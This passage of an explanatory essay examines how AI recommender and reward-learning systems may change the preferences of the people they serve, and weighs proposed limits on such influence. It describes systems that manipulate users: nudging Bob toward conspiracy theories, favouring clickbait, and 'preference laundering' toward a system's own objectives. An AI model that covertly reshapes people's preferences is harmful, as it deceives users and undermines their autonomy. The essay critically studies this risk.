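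The told-in-advance test in effect gives a veto to a better-informed initial self, and the asked-afterwards test gives one to the final self. ParetoUD is stricter because it gives a veto to every self the person might become. It also compares each policy only with doing nothing, whereas the regret proposal treats doing nothing as another choice that someone might regret.

Planning further ahead helps in some cases and does harm in others. A recommender system that looks only one step ahead will favour clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can learn that clickbait makes users lose trust. But under real-time reward, a longer horizon also makes it worth converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two possible sets of preferences, real-time reward always leads the system to influence the person over a long enough horizon if the person would give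 higher average scores after the change.

### Setting limits on influence

One response is to allow systems to influence people, but only so much. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise ParetoUD for collapsing into inaction. This is slightly unfair, because the rule does choose something better when all the versions agree, but they are probably right that this would be rare. They propose several limits that a system must respect while it tries to improve someone's life. Two of them are

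dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by the final self ≤ ε,

total over time of the gap between her preferences with the system and without it ≤ B.

The first requirement resembles the asked-afterwards test, except that it measures the size of the dissatisfaction. The second is meant to stop the system from meeting the first by changing the person's preferences. Suppose someone's liking for long books would stay at 6 out of 10 without a recommender system, but falls to 5, 4 and 3 over three years with it. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If B is 5, the total exceeds it and the designers have to change the system.

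A slower decline to 5.5, 5 and 4.5 would total only 3, so the limit would allow it, while a good teacher who raised the figure to 7, 8 and 9 would exceed the limit. Kanwal and Tran also cap how far preferences can diverge at any one time, but this cap wouldn't distinguish the teacher from the recommender system either. They suggest comparing educational software with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. They also acknowledge that "no intervention" is a poor standard for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction, and that their limits reflect normative choices.

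Another approach is to judge the manner of the influence rather than its size. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, describes manipulation as covertly steering people in ways they can't reflectively endorse. It argues that such systems do this by design, because they rely on signals such as watch time, which are a poor guide to what people want to want. Someone may watch a video only because it caught her eye. Asking her about it would improve on watch time, but the system may have shaped her answer too. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' wishes towards its own objectives and then appears to serve those wishes. If Bob has become a sincere believer, he may endorse the way he became one.

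### What someone would have to decide

A good enough simulation could show how each job would change Ruth, what she would say afterwards, and whether the change would last. It could also show whether her friend had deceived her along the way.

It couldn't show how much weight tonight's Ruth should have, and the choice between her two jobs in the example above depends on that weight. Carroll and colleagues assume that we already know every set of preferences a person could have and how each would arise, and they still find no option without a serious drawback. They add that the right option may depend on what the numbers represent. Suppose that instead of showing Bob conspiracy theories, the system nags him to exercise. He hates exercising the first time and then wants to keep going. Every number is the same, but most of us would be happy for the system to change him, because we think exercise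 is good for people and conspiracy theories aren't.

Ruth's friend could let her make some of these decisions herself by asking her tonight which changes in herself she would welcome, and ignoring any later approval that depended on any other change. This seems a respectful way to advise an adult, and it would let her say that she would be happy to become more ambitious but not to stop caring about her family. But her judgement tonight would then settle who she may become, and it could be wrong. In one of Harman's examples, someone who likes her tendency to challenge authority is thinking of joining the Army Reserves, which would make her more respectful of authority. She would come to value this change, but if a friend asked her beforehand which changes she would welcome, she might well leave it out.
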